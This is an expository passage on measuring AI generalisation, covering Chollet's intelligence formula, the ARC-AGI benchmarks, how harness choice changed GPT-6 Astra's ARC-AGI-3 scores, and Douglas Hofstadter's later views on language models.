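Generalisation difficulty is the part of a task's solution that is missing from the best short explanation of the training examples. Prior knowledge is the part the system had before it began learning, and experience is the relevant information it received in training.

Suppose two recognisers read barless A's equally well, and that for both the difficulty is 0.6 and prior knowledge is 0.2. A recogniser with experience of 0.4 scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1, while one with experience of 2.8 scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. In practice, the larger training set might also include barless A's, which would lower the difficulty and reduce the second score further. Block's table would get little credit for its perfect answers, because its makers supplied them all as prior knowledge. Chollet defines these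 quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain things. No general procedure can compute those lengths, so his formula is more useful for guiding the design of tests than for scoring them.

He designed such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles exclude language and assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object. Letters would be poor material for this test because adult readers have had years of unmeasured practice with them.

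ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI system that needs fewer actions has learned the level from less experience of it. The count excludes what the system learned in training and what people learned before playing, so it covers only part of the experience in Chollet's formula.

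### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

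The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results, in per cent, separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

At every setting, the choice of harness changed the score by at least 35 points, while the amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter results show that Astra could work out many of the games it failed under Standard. Most of its Standard failures were therefore failures of performance in Firestone's sense, caused by limits on how much of its earlier thinking it could keep. A tester who had only the Standard results might have wrongly concluded that Astra could not work out those games.

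Which set-up is fair depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems closer to how people play in one respect, because people remember what they were just thinking without writing it down. A third harness let Astra write and run its own code, which the human players could not do, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

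OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once its reasoning was retained. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

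With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. This matches the position it says it made clear at the launch, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

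### Hofstadter's later views

Hofstadter had been a forceful critic of early language models. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts a June 2023 podcast interview in which he described a painful change of mind. He was especially surprised that feed-forward networks, which pass information in one direction, could produce something like deep thinking, because his own theory is that the self is a kind of loop. According to the post, he had expressed similar worries in private since at least 2014, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked.

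Hofstadter feared AI but did not admire it. In *The Atlantic* in July 2023 he called large language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", according to kwnorton's *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. Two years later he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still frightened. In the 1990s he had written an essay about humanity's successors called "Who will be we, in 2493?". He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and now wondered whether it should be 2033.

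He remains unimpressed by what chatbots write about their own minds. In a letter that Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a reader that such passages sounded like regurgitated science fiction. He blamed the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people credit a program with more understanding than it has.

The latest statement is Hofstadter's May 2026 paper, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", which kwnorton quotes at length in a personal blog post written with AI help. Hofstadter sums up his view as "Meaning is as meaning does", by which he means that when words behave like the things they refer to, they mean those things and there is thinking behind them. He uses both arguments discussed above. A model asked how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail gave a plan that fitted the real world remarkably well, which he counts in its favour.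 But the model added that the nail's sharp tip would stop the nail rolling off. Another model, tested by Mitchell, proposed balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Such blunders make Hofstadter doubt whether language models have concepts at all, and he admits the doubt is "a huge relief".

He holds that the systems mean something, though so far only to a limited extent, and that no sharp line separates having meanings from being conscious. He suspects that a machine with a real "I" may exist by 2033. Block's table is a problem for the slogan because its words would fit the world as well as a person's, without any thinking behind them.
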